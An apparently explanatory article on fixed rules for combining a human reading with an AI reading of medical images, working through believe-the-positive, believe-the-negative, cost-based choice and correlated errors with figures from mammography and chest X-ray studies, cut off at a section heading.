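# Fixed rules for combining a human reading with an AI reading: believe the positive, believe the negative, averaging and confidence-based selection

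## What a fixed combination rule does

A fixed combination rule is a formula, chosen in advance, that turns a human's judgment and an AI system's judgment of the same case into a single decision. No person reviews the case afterwards. Most research on such rules concerns medical images, especially mammograms, the breast X-rays that screening programmes take of women without symptoms. In screening, the decision is whether to call a woman back for further tests. A smaller body of research covers face matching, forecasting and general classification.

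Suppose a radiologist and an AI each score the same mammogram for suspicion on a scale from 0 to 100, where anything above 50 counts as positive. The radiologist gives it 10 and the AI gives it 80. Each judgment is a *reading*, as long as neither reader has seen the other's. The main rules give different results for this mammogram.

In this example, the radiologist scores a woman's exam 10, the AI scores it 80, and the recall cutoff is 50. The believe-the-positive rule, or OR rule, recalls her because one positive reading is enough. The believe-the-negative rule, or AND rule, requires two positive readings, so her result is normal. Averaging the scores with equal weights gives (10 + 80) / 2 = 45, which is below the cutoff, so she is not recalled. If the AI gets 60% of the weight, the average rises to 52 and she is recalled. Confidence-based selection uses the reading with the higher confidence.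 If confidence is measured by distance from the cutoff, the radiologist's reading (40 points away) is chosen over the AI's (30 points away), and the result is normal. Another version uses the AI reading alone only when its score is extreme, for example below 5 or above 95, and otherwise leaves the decision to the radiologist, as it would here.

Which rule is best depends on how many cancers each one detects and how many false alarms it causes over thousands of women, so a single case cannot show it. Comparing the rules on these counts requires a few standard measures.

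### Measuring one reader

Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that a reader calls positive, and specificity is the share of truly negative cases that a reader calls negative. The textbook chapter *Binary diagnostic tests* uses a mammography study in which 4,514 women had a positive result and 117,841 a negative one. Breast cancer was present in 629 of the women with a positive result and 97 of those with a negative result. Sensitivity was therefore 629 out of 726, or 86.6%, and specificity was 117,744 out of 121,629, or 96.8%. Prevalence, the share of the women who had the disease, was about 6 in 1,000.

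A woman with a positive result wants to know how likely it is to be right. Positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, gives that probability, which here is 629 out of 4,514, or 13.9%. Sensitivity and specificity do not give it, as *Diagnostic tests 2* (Altman and Bland, 1994) pointed out. Negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct, here 99.9%. The positive predictive value is low because women without cancer outnumber women with it by more than 160 to one, so even a 3% error rate among them produces 3,885 false positives.

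Predictive values therefore change with prevalence. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025) used a test set in which 250 of 500 women had cancer. This design is common because it needs fewer cases. A reader with the sensitivity and specificity just given would have a positive predictive value of about 96% on such a set.

Measured sensitivity depends on which cases count as truly positive. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, followed 45,602 British women for 39 months and also counted cancers found between screens or at the next screen as positives. The usual process with two human readers had a sensitivity of 48.0% by that definition, compared with 92.6% when only cancers found at the original screening were counted.

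A reader that produces a score also needs an operating threshold, the score above which a case counts as positive. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) compared three thresholds in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*. They ran a commercial AI on Norwegian screening images and flagged the highest-scoring 10%, 3% or 1%. The specificity and positive predictive value at each threshold can also be calculated from their counts.

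| Share of examinations flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80.1% | 90.5% | 6.1% |
| 3% | 67.0% | 97.5% | 17.1% |
| 1% | 50.6% | 99.4% | 38.8% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off at every threshold, with sensitivity on one axis and the false-positive rate (1 minus specificity) on the other. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1; Hovda and colleagues measured 0.92. A human who only says yes or no appears as a single point on the same plot.

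An OR rule raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, but lowering the AI's threshold does the same without a human reading. Under any combination rule, adding the human reading is useful only if the combined result lies above the AI's own ROC curve.

Calibration is a separate property. A reader is calibrated if about 70% of the cases it gives a probability of 70% are positive, and likewise for other probabilities. A ROC curve does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every probability turns 70% into 49% but leaves the order unchanged. Hovda and colleagues tested an AI whose scores run from 0 to 1 and rise with suspicion, but they do not present those scores as probabilities. The midpoint of a scale is not a natural cutoff either. *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection* selected a cutoff of 35, which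 gave a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.78. OR and AND use only the two yes/no calls, so they do not need calibrated scores. Averaging and confidence-based selection compare numbers across readers, so the 40 points against 30 in the opening example mean little unless both scales mean the same thing.

### Two readings, four outcomes

Two yes/no readings of one case can come out in four ways: both positive, human only, AI only, or both negative. Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, provide a full set of numbers. An emergency physician and a commercial AI separately checked the chest X-rays of 920 patients for eight findings, such as a collapsed lung or a broken rib. A CT scan within four hours supplied the truth. That made 7,360 judgments per reader, 1,232 of them on findings that CT confirmed.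 The rates that they report for each reader and each rule imply this split:

| | Both positive | AI only | Physician only | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding present on CT | 45% | 28% | 17% | 10% |
| Finding absent on CT | 0.5% | 2.5% | 7% | 90% |

When the human and the AI agree, a sensible yes/no rule follows them, so such rules differ only in how they treat two groups of discordant cases, those that only the AI calls positive and those that only the physician calls positive. This leaves four possible rules. The OR rule calls both groups positive and has a sensitivity of 45 + 28 + 17 = 90%. The AND rule calls both negative and has a sensitivity of 45%. Counting only the AI-only group as positive is the same as following the AI (73%), and counting only the physician-only group as positive is the same as following the physician (62%). The second row of the table shows that the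 OR rule raises a false alarm on 10% of absent findings and the AND rule on 0.5%.

Roughly 69% of the AI-only calls were correct, compared with about a third of the physician-only calls. OR and AND treat these two discordant groups alike despite the difference. Rules that use scores can accept some cases in a group and reject others. With a common cutoff, averaging never overturns an agreement (two scores above 50 cannot average below 50), but it can accept an AI-only call with an AI score of 91 and reject one with a score of 55.

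Damar and Yaman describe a patient from each group. In a 25-year-old man with shortness of breath, the AI gave a score of 91 for a collapsed lung, which the physician did not see and CT confirmed. In a 58-year-old man with a cough, the physician spotted a partly collapsed area of lung that the AI had scored at 50 or below. An OR rule catches both cases, while an AND rule misses both. The software did not report scores of 50 or below, so it is impossible to know what averaging would have done with the 58-year-old. For the same reason, the investigators could not draw a ROC curve, so it is unknown whether a lower AI threshold alone would have matched the OR rule. The percentages also come from only one physician, who worked without the patients' histories, and from patients whom doctors had already referred for CT.

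No rule that combines two yes/no readings can catch a case that both readers miss. In the chest study, the share of such cases depended heavily on the finding, with both readers missing 1.5% of collapsed lungs but 22.4% of nodules and masses. *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures* applied an OR rule to a radiologist's and an AI's readings of hip fractures in which the bone had not shifted, and reported that both missed only two of 197 fractures.

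### Arrangements that keep a human in the decision

Hospitals often combine human and AI readings without a fixed rule, for example by showing the AI's output to the human, who then decides. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied such a system in Germany in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. When a radiologist marks an examination as unsuspicious and the AI rates it highly suspicious, an alert appears, which the radiologist accepts or rejects. Alerts appeared in 2,233 examinations, all of which an OR rule would have called positive. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer.

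The other way is arbitration, in which one or more further humans review disagreements or flagged cases. Warren and colleagues replaced the second reader with an AI at two screening centres, one of which arbitrated only disagreements and the other every recall. Under the OR rule, which counts a recall by either reader as final, sensitivity was 65.4% and specificity was 88.2%. After arbitration by pairs of human readers, sensitivity was 49.2% and specificity was 96.8%, so any result "with AI" depends on which arrangement produced it.

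A fixed rule also requires the human to record a reading before seeing the AI's, because the AI's reading can change the human's. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The AI was fictitious and the experimenters made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong, so the drop may differ in size with a working product. Radiologists also revise their readings in response to real systems. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, one reader switched 66 recorded calls from positive to negative after seeing the AI's output, and another switched 102. Together, they switched six from negative to positive.

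Readers are not always drawn towards the AI's opinion. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) found that second readers had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI rather than a colleague.

Either way, the formula's inputs are no longer what its designer assumed. Suppose the radiologist in the opening example sees the AI's 80 and moves halfway towards it, from 10 to 45. The equal-weight average rises from 45 to 62.5, which flips the decision. The AI's opinion is now counted twice, so its actual weight is three quarters. If the radiologist simply copied the AI, the two would never disagree, and every rule would return the AI's answer.

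### Where the names come from

The rules predate the AI systems and come from the statistics of diagnostic tests, where a doctor has two results for one patient and needs one diagnosis. The names "believe the positive" and "believe the negative" go back at least to Marshall's *The Predictive Value of Simple Rules for Combining Two Diagnostic Tests* (*Biometrics*, 1989). *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) lists "Any+" and "Both+" as alternatives. It also lists "believe the extreme", in which only patients with an unclear first result take the second test. This is close to confidence-based selection. Some OR rules are routine in medicine. *Multiple tests and multivariable decision rules* (Newman and Kohn, 2019) cites the Ottawa Ankle Rule, under which a doctor orders an X-ray if the patient shows any one of several signs.

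Clinicians also distinguish parallel testing, in which every patient takes both tests, from serial testing, in which the first result determines whether the patient takes the second. Radiopaedia's *Sensitivity and specificity of multiple tests* separates this distinction from the choice between "and" and "or", which concerns how to interpret the results. But Dewey's *Series and parallel interpretation of tests*, a column on testing farm animals, uses "series interpretation" to mean the AND rule itself.

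The overlap arises because the first result can make a second reading unnecessary. Under an AND rule a negative first result decides the case, and under an OR rule a positive one does. With the mammography counts given earlier, a serial AND rule would avoid 96% of second readings and a serial OR rule less than 4%. The drawback, if the human goes second, is that a radiologist who receives only the cases the AI has flagged knows the AI's decision before looking at the image.

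## The arithmetic of the OR and AND rules

How well either rule performs depends on how often each reader errs and on how often both err on the same case. The calculation is simplest when the errors are independent. This means that when a patient has a collapsed lung, the physician is equally likely to miss it whether or not the AI does. When a patient doesn't have one, the physician is equally likely to raise a false alarm whether or not the AI does.

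In the chest X-ray study, Damar and Yaman measured a sensitivity of 73.0% and a specificity of 97.0% for the AI, and 62.0% and 92.5% for the emergency physician. The AI missed 27% of the findings that CT confirmed, and the physician missed 38%. An OR rule misses a finding only if both readers miss it. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.27 × 0.38 = 10.3% of findings, so the rule has a sensitivity of 89.7%. The rule correctly reports a finding as absent only if both readers do, which gives a specificity of 0.970 × 0.925, also 89.7% by coincidence.

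An AND rule detects a finding only if both readers detect it, so its sensitivity is 0.730 × 0.620 = 45.3%. It raises a false alarm only if both readers do, which happens 0.030 × 0.075 = 0.2% of the time, for a specificity of 99.8%. In general, with Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and a number for each reader:

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 − (1 − Se₁) × (1 − Se₂) | Sp₁ × Sp₂ |
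| AND | Se₁ × Se₂ | 1 − (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) |

The measured results were very close to these predictions. The OR rule had 90.0% sensitivity and 90.0% specificity, and the AND rule had 45.0% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity. The largest difference was in the number of false alarms the two readers shared, which was 28, about twice the 14 expected if their false alarms were independent.

Other pairs of readings fit the formulas less well. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) compared hospital radiologists with three AI products on 3,902 head CT scans, 176 of which showed bleeding inside the skull. The radiologist who read each scan first missed 24 bleeds and the best product missed 17. If their errors had been independent, they would have missed about two bleeds in common, but they missed seven. Fanshawe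 and colleagues give an example with a stool test for bowel cancer that patients took twice. The first test had a sensitivity of 90%, so the formula predicts 99% for an OR rule over both tests. The real figure was still 90%, because the repeat test missed the same cancer as the first. The data contained only ten cancers, so one patient accounts for the whole shortfall, but shared errors do generally reduce what an OR rule adds.

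### Limits that hold for any pair of readers

The two readers' sensitivities limit the sensitivity of each rule to a range, even if nobody knows how their errors overlap. The AI detected 73% of the findings and the physician 62%. These percentages add up to 135%, so at least 35% of the findings must be in both sets. The overlap cannot exceed 62%, the size of the smaller set. The sensitivity of the AND rule therefore lies between 35% and 62%. The sensitivity of the OR rule lies between 73%, if the physician finds nothing that the AI misses, and 100%.

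The same reasoning applies to false alarms. Broemeling (2011), in *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, takes two of these limits from the biostatistician Margaret Pepe. Under an OR rule, the false-positive rate never exceeds the sum of the two readers' false-positive rates. Under an AND rule, sensitivity never falls below the sum of the two sensitivities minus 1. The full set of limits for the chest study is:

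| | Lowest possible | If independent | Measured | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR sensitivity | 73.0% | 89.7% | 90.0% | 100% |
| OR specificity | 89.5% | 89.7% | 90.0% | 92.5% |
| AND sensitivity | 35.0% | 45.3% | 45.0% | 62.0% |
| AND specificity | 97.0% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 100% |

The ranges for specificity are only 3 points wide, because the AI's false-positive rate was 3% and the overlap between the two readers' false positives cannot be larger than that. The ranges for sensitivity are 27 points wide. When at least one reader has few false positives, a hospital can predict the specificity of an OR rule quite well from the readers' separate results, but it cannot predict the sensitivity without testing both readers on the same patients.

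With less specific tests, an OR rule produces more false alarms, and their number is harder to predict. Broemeling works through hypothetical data on CT and MRI for lung cancer, in which the two scans have false-positive rates of 29% and 38%. The false-positive rate of an OR rule could then be as high as 67%, the sum of the two. The data suggest that the rule would detect 92% of the cancers but would also call 58% of people without cancer positive.

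The limits also help identify results that no OR rule could produce. Järlevi and colleagues report that combining the first radiologist with the best AI product raised sensitivity from 86.4% to 96.0% and left specificity at the radiologist's own 99.4%. But an OR rule can never be more specific than its less specific reader, which here was the AI at 99.0%. Their "idealized" OR model exceeds this limit because it counts the AI's correct detections but assumes that a radiologist dismisses all of its false alarms and never dismisses a real bleed. The radiologist had 21 false positives and the AI had 39, so a true OR rule would have had between 39 and 60, for a specificity between 98.4% and 99.0%. Between 74% and 81% of its positive results would have been correct, compared with 88.9% in the idealized model. The sensitivity would still be 96.0%, since the assumption affects only the false alarms.

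### What one rule gains, the other loses

The sensitivities of the OR and AND rules always have the same sum as the sensitivities of the two readers. A finding that both readers detect counts twice in the readers' total detections and twice in the rules' total, once under OR and once under AND. A finding that only one reader detects counts once in each total, because it is positive only under OR. The same is true of specificity, because correct negative calls can be counted in this way too.

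| Decision follows | Findings detected (of 1,232) | False alarms (of 6,128) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 899 | 181 | 93.0% |
| Physician alone | 764 | 462 | 87.4% |
| OR rule | 1,109 | 615 | 90.0% |
| AND rule | 554 | 28 | 90.4% |

In the chest study, the two readers' detections add up to 899 + 764 = 1,663, the same total as for the OR and AND rules (1,109 + 554). For a given pair of readers, anything that raises the sensitivity of the OR rule, such as less overlap between their detections, lowers the sensitivity of the AND rule by the same amount.

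Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, derive this identity for an AI and a radiologist and note that it holds however their scores are correlated. It can be used to calculate one rule's results from published results for the other. In one of their mammography test sets, the radiologists had a sensitivity of 76.3% and a specificity of 76.8%, and the AI had 72.3% and 70.0% at one of its thresholds. An AND rule had a sensitivity of 62.2% and a specificity of 93.4%. An OR rule on the same images must therefore have a sensitivity of 76.3 + 72.3 − 62.2 = 86.4% and a specificity of 76.8 + 70.0 − 93.4 = 53.4%, which means it would call nearly half of the images without cancer positive.

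The same identity holds for accuracy, the share of all calls that are correct. The average accuracy of the two rules equals the average accuracy of the two readers, so OR and AND cannot both beat the better reader. In the chest study, neither rule beat the AI alone, which was right 93.0% of the time, compared with about 90% for either rule.

These results come from one physician and only from patients referred for CT. Damar and Yaman planned the two rules in advance but simulated them from recorded readings, and no patient's treatment depended on either. Emergency doctors could also see the AI's output in their image viewer when they decided whom to scan. If a positive AI result made a scan more likely, the sample contains too many findings that the AI caught and too few that it missed. The CT standard was also demanding, because some small findings that are clear on CT do not show on an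 X-ray.

Reporting the false-positive rate per judgment rather than per patient also understates how many false alarms the OR rule would produce in practice. With eight judgments per patient, the rule's 10% rate per judgment amounted to 615 false alarms among 920 patients, or about two for every three patients, compared with one for every five from the AI alone.

### Choosing a rule by the cost of errors

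Accuracy counts a missed collapsed lung and an unnecessary second look as equally bad. Damar and Yaman argue that missing a collapsed lung or a tumour carries much more risk than checking a false alarm. Accounting for this difference requires a separate weight for each kind of error.

Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Take a group of cases with the same pair of readings, such as all those that only the AI calls positive, and let p be the share in which the finding is really there. Calling the whole group positive costs (1 − p) × C_FP per case on average, because the errors are then the cases without the finding. Calling it negative costs p × C_FN. The positive call is cheaper when

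p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives this cutoff for any decision between two classes. The best decision can therefore go against the more probable answer. A bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate, because paying out on a fraud costs much more than annoying a customer. Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. C_FP should be the extra cost of a false positive compared with a correct negative, and C_FN the extra cost of a miss compared with a correct detection. For example, any cost of treating a detected collapsed lung must be subtracted from the cost of missing one.

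*Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains the cutoff using the example of a prostate biopsy. A man who would agree to a biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20% treats a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, since 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%.

In the chest study, the four possible pairs of readings had very different shares of real findings:

| Readings | Finding present on CT | Finding absent on CT | Share present |
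|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 554 | 28 | 95% |
| AI only | 345 | 153 | 69% |
| Physician only | 210 | 434 | 33% |
| Both negative | 123 | 5,513 | 2% |

If the cutoff is below 33%, both discordant groups exceed it and the OR rule is best. Between 33% and 69%, only the AI-only calls exceed it, so the best policy is to follow the AI and ignore the physician. Above 69%, neither group exceeds it and the AND rule is best. Equivalently, OR is best when a miss is more than about 2.1 times as bad as a false alarm, and AND is best when a false alarm is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a miss. Following the physician alone is never best, because the cutoff would have to be both below 33% to accept the physician-only calls and above 69% to reject the AI-only calls.

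If a miss is more than 45 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff for calling a finding present falls below 2%, which is how often a finding was present when both readers saw nothing. The least harmful policy is then to treat every patient as positive, even when both readers agree that nothing is there. Here that would mean a CT scan for everyone.

When false positives and false negatives count equally, the cutoff is 50%, which is in the range where the AI alone is best, so the AI alone had the highest accuracy. When the physician called a case positive and the AI called it negative, the physician was wrong two times out of three, so adding those positive calls to the AI's created more errors than it removed.

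Net benefit, the measure used in decision curve analysis, shows how much the choice of rule matters. It is the number of true positives minus C_FP / C_FN times the number of false positives. The following figures are per 1,000 judgments in the chest study.

| Decision follows | Miss 4 times as bad (cutoff 20%) | Equal costs (cutoff 50%) | False alarm 4 times as bad (cutoff 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
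| AI alone | 116 | 98 | 24 |
| Physician alone | 88 | 41 | −147 |
| OR rule | 130 | 67 | −184 |
| AND rule | 74 | 71 | 60 |

A negative value means the hospital would do better to call every finding absent. The OR rule is the best choice in the first column and the worst in the last, while the AI alone has a positive net benefit in all three. Following the AI alone is therefore safer than using the OR rule for a hospital that is unsure how to weigh false positives against missed findings.

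The pooled shares also hide differences between findings. Damar and Yaman's results for each finding imply these counts:

| Finding | AI-only calls that CT confirmed | Physician-only calls that CT confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 31 of 33 (94%) | 5 of 28 (18%) |
| Rib fracture | 44 of 53 (83%) | 13 of 30 (43%) |
| Nodule or mass | 44 of 55 (80%) | 14 of 39 (36%) |
| Fluid around the lung | 51 of 68 (75%) | 28 of 74 (38%) |
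| Lung opacity | 48 of 73 (66%) | 49 of 140 (35%) |
| Consolidation (filled air spaces) | 60 of 93 (65%) | 42 of 107 (39%) |
| Atelectasis (partial collapse) | 42 of 69 (61%) | 38 of 105 (36%) |
| Fluid in the lung tissue | 25 of 54 (46%) | 21 of 121 (17%) |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, following the AI is best for seven of the eight findings. The exception is fluid in the lung tissue, where fewer than half of the AI-only calls were right and the AND rule was slightly more accurate than the AI alone (92.1% against 91.6%). If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the OR rule is best for six findings, and the AI alone is best for collapsed lungs and fluid in the lung tissue. Some of these results depend on very few cases. For collapsed lungs, if one more of the physician's 28 calls had been confirmed, the confirmed share would have exceeded the 20% cutoff.

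The criterion for choosing between the rules uses only the discordant cases, so it works even if nobody checks the patients whom both readers call negative. Such patients often go unchecked because doctors rarely order a biopsy after two normal results. In a version of Broemeling's hypothetical lung cancer data, 21 patients with two negative scans never have a biopsy, so the sensitivity of either scan cannot be calculated. Cancer is present in 12 of the 21 patients who are positive only on CT (57%) and in 9 of the 22 who are positive only on MRI (41%). If a missed cancer and a false alarm are equally bad, these two shares are enough to show that the best policy is to follow CT.

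### How prevalence changes the best rule

The shares in the discordant groups depend on how common the finding is. In the chest study, CT confirmed 17% of the findings that the readers judged. Suppose the same physician and AI, with all their error rates unchanged, read X-rays in a population where only 2% of the judgments concern a finding that is present. Of 10,000 judgments, 200 would involve a real finding and 9,800 would not.

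| Readings | Finding present | Finding absent | Share present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| AI only | 56 | 245 | 19% |
| Physician only | 34 | 694 | 5% |
| Both negative | 20 | 8,816 | 0.2% |

The OR rule is now best only if the cutoff is below 5%, meaning that a miss is at least about 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The AI alone is best between 5% and 19%, and the AND rule is best between 19% and 67%. A hospital that considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm has a cutoff of 20%, so it should use the OR rule on the patients in the study but the AND rule at 2% prevalence, even though the readers and the relative harm of the two errors are the same.

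The prevalences at which the best rule changes can be calculated from odds. The AI-only pattern occurred in 28.0% of present findings and 2.5% of absent ones, so it is 11.2 times as common when the finding is present. For the physician-only pattern the ratio is 2.4. Multiplying either ratio by the odds of the finding in the population gives the odds that the finding is present in cases with that pattern, and a positive call does less expected harm when those odds exceed C_FP / C_FN. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the OR rule is best above a prevalence of about 9%, the AI alone between about 2.2% and 9%, and the AND rule below about 2.2%. Halving the odds of the finding has the same effect on the choice as halving the harm of a miss.

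The choice of rule is therefore especially sensitive to where the evidence comes from. If a test set has a much higher share of cancers than a screening programme, positive calls made by only one reader look more reliable than they would be in screening, which favours the OR rule.

The recalculation assumes that only the prevalence changes, so positive cases still resemble the old positive cases and negative cases the old negative ones. Elkan makes the same assumption in proving how probabilities shift with the base rate. Real populations often violate it. Patients with mild symptoms may have smaller, less visible findings, which would lower sensitivity, but they may also have fewer other illnesses that could cause false alarms. The 2% table therefore shows the direction and rough size of the effect, and the actual shares would have to come from readings in the new population.

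### Effects on predictive values

Fanshawe and colleagues explain in their review that, in most realistic situations, an OR rule lowers the positive predictive value and raises the negative predictive value, and an AND rule does the opposite. The figures for the chest study, and the same figures recalculated for a prevalence of 2%, mostly follow this pattern.

| Decision follows | Positive results correct (study) | Negative results correct (study) | Positive results correct (at 2%) | Negative results correct (at 2%) |
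|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 83.2% | 94.7% | 33.5% | 99.4% |
| Physician alone | 62.3% | 92.4% | 14.4% | 99.2% |
| OR rule | 64.3% | 97.8% | 15.5% | 99.8% |
| AND rule | 95.2% | 90.0% | 66.8% | 98.9% |

The exception is that the OR rule's positive results were correct slightly more often than the physician's, at 64.3% compared with 62.3%. An OR rule keeps all of the physician's positive calls and adds those that only the AI makes. Because 69% of the added calls were correct, they raised the positive predictive value. Compared with the AI alone, the rule adds the calls that only the physician makes. Only 33% of these were correct, so the positive predictive value fell from 83.2% to 64.3%. Whether an OR rule lowers the positive predictive value therefore depends on which reader it replaces.

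The negative predictive value rises more dependably. An OR rule removes the cases that only the physician called positive from the AI's negative results, which helps as long as real findings are more common in those cases than in the remaining negatives. The physician's call only has to add some information to the AI's. It may not do so if the two readers' errors are strongly correlated, and to different degrees in patients with and without the disease. Fanshawe and colleagues say the usual pattern may not hold in this situation.

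High negative predictive values are easy to misread when prevalence is low. At 2% prevalence, calling every finding absent would be right 98% of the time. The AND rule has a negative predictive value of 98.9%, although it misses more than half of the real findings.

### Three or more readings

With two readings, a rule can require either one positive call or two. A third reading adds an intermediate option, the majority rule, which requires two positive calls out of three. This rule can achieve both higher sensitivity and higher specificity than a single reader. Suppose three readers each have a sensitivity of 76% and a false-positive rate of 34%, with independent errors. At least two of them detect a given cancer with probability 0.76³ + 3 × 0.76² × 0.24 = 85%, and at least two raise a false alarm with probability 0.34³ + 3 × 0.34² × 0.66 = 27%. An OR rule over two such readers would detect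 94% of the cancers but raise false alarms on 56% of the women without cancer.

A quorum rule calls a case positive when the share of positive readings reaches a set threshold. OR is the quorum rule with the lowest possible threshold, and AND is the one with the highest. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) tested such rules on pooled readings from radiologists, without any AI. They used 16,813 readings of 182 test-set mammograms by 101 American radiologists. They drew random groups of up to 15 radiologists and compared each group's decision with the known diagnosis. On average, a single radiologist had a sensitivity of 76.2% and a false-positive rate of 33.6%.

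A quorum helps when its threshold lies between those two averages. In a large group of independent readers, about 76% vote to recall a woman with cancer and about 34% vote to recall a woman without it, so a simple majority works. The physician in the chest study detected only 33% of nodules and masses and raised false alarms on 3% of the patients without one. If many such readers voted independently, a majority would miss almost every nodule or mass, while a quorum of 15% or 20% would find most of them.

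Wolf and colleagues adjusted the threshold on half of the mammograms and tested it on the other half. Groups of five raised sensitivity to 86.1% with about the same false-positive rate as a single radiologist, or cut the false-positive rate to 22.6% with about the same sensitivity. The groups were also more accurate than their best member, and most of the gain came from the first nine radiologists. These gains are well below what independent errors would give, because radiologists find many of the same cases difficult. With a simple majority vote, five independent readers with the average rates would reach 91% sensitivity and a 21% false-positive rate, improving each measure by more than the real groups did when they improved only that one.

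The best-performing version gave better readers more weight, counting each vote in proportion to the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the reader's accuracy. With only two readers and a threshold of half the total weight, this method always follows the better one. In the chest study, the AI's vote would weigh 2.6 and the physician's 1.9, so the AI's reading would decide every disagreement. The cost criterion leads to the same policy when costs are equal.

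Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, applied a majority rule, with an AI as one of three voters, to 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye that three retina specialists had labelled separately. The AI and one specialist judge each photograph, and a second specialist settles disagreements. Because the second specialist's label came from an independent reading, this arbitration is mathematically the same as a majority vote. The third vote matters only when the first two differ, so the specialists would have had to read each photograph 1.02 to 1.11 times on average, compared with 2.00 to 2.10 times when all three voters were human.

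Replacing one of the three specialists with the AI made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity for diabetic damage to the retina or for blocked retinal veins. For the third disease, age-related macular degeneration, which affects the centre of the retina, the three specialists together had a sensitivity of 84.5%. With the AI in place of one specialist, sensitivity ranged from 84.2% to 95.0%, depending on which specialist it replaced, and specificity fell from 100% but never below 97.8%.

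The manufacturer chose a threshold aimed at 99% sensitivity, so the AI raised many false alarms, and the vote removed most of them. For blocked veins, the two specialists together overruled at least 490 of the AI's 492 false alarms. The vote was much less effective against the AI's misses, because both specialists had to see what the AI had not. For macular degeneration, it corrected between 2 and 20 of the AI's 67 misses. The comparison favours the all-human vote, since the same three specialists' labels helped to define the correct answer. However, two of the investigators work for the company that makes the AI, which could bias the study in the AI's favour.

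## How shared errors change what each rule gains

In the head CT study, the radiologist and the best AI product missed more of the same bleeds than they would have if their errors were independent. This is an example of conditional dependence, which means that two readings agree more or less often than expected by chance among cases with the same true status. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that the sensitivity of one test then differs according to the result of the other. In the CT study, the AI missed 7% of the bleeds that the radiologist detected but 29% of those that the radiologist missed.

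### Why a human and an AI miss the same cases

*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* accepts the assumption that two tests err independently only when the tests are based on different biology, such as inspecting tissue for damage and testing it for a microbe's genetic material. A radiologist and an AI reading the same mammogram have the same evidence, so a tumour that barely shows on the image is hard for both to detect. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), citing a mammography study by Jiang and colleagues, calls this a partly shared blind spot and adds that both readers may also fail on ambiguous or atypical cases.

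Differences in difficulty between cases are enough to make two readers' errors dependent, even if neither reader influences the other. Suppose half of all cancers are obvious and half are faint. Each reader detects 90% of the obvious ones and 50% of the faint ones, and within each half their errors are independent. Each reader's overall sensitivity is 70%, so if their errors were independent overall, both would miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cancers. Instead, both miss 1% of the obvious cancers and 25% of the faint ones, or 13% overall.

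Dense breast tissue can hide a tumour, which makes mammograms harder to read. In a Swedish dataset that Mastrianni and colleagues analysed, the AI's area under the ROC curve fell from 0.95 in the least dense breasts to 0.86 in the densest, and the radiologists' fell from 0.92 to 0.78. Yet density explains little of the dependence between the two readings. Among women with cancer, the correlation between the radiologist's call and the AI's score was 0.67 overall and still between 0.60 and 0.67 within each of four density groups. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.) Other features, perhaps the size or shape of the tumour, must account for most of the dependence.

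In at least one task outside medicine, AI systems' errors correlate more with each other than with human errors. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people with four AI models at detecting synthetic images. Across 999 images, correctness correlated at 0.66 to 0.84 between pairs of models, but only at 0.26 to 0.34 between the humans and each model.

Dependence is also not always positive. In the chest X-ray study, the correlation between the physician's and the AI's calls was about −0.01 among findings that were present. Some pairs of tests have clearly negative dependence. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives the example of a PCR test and an antibody test for the coronavirus. Antibodies can take weeks to appear, and by then the PCR test is likely to be negative again.

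### Adding dependence to the formulas

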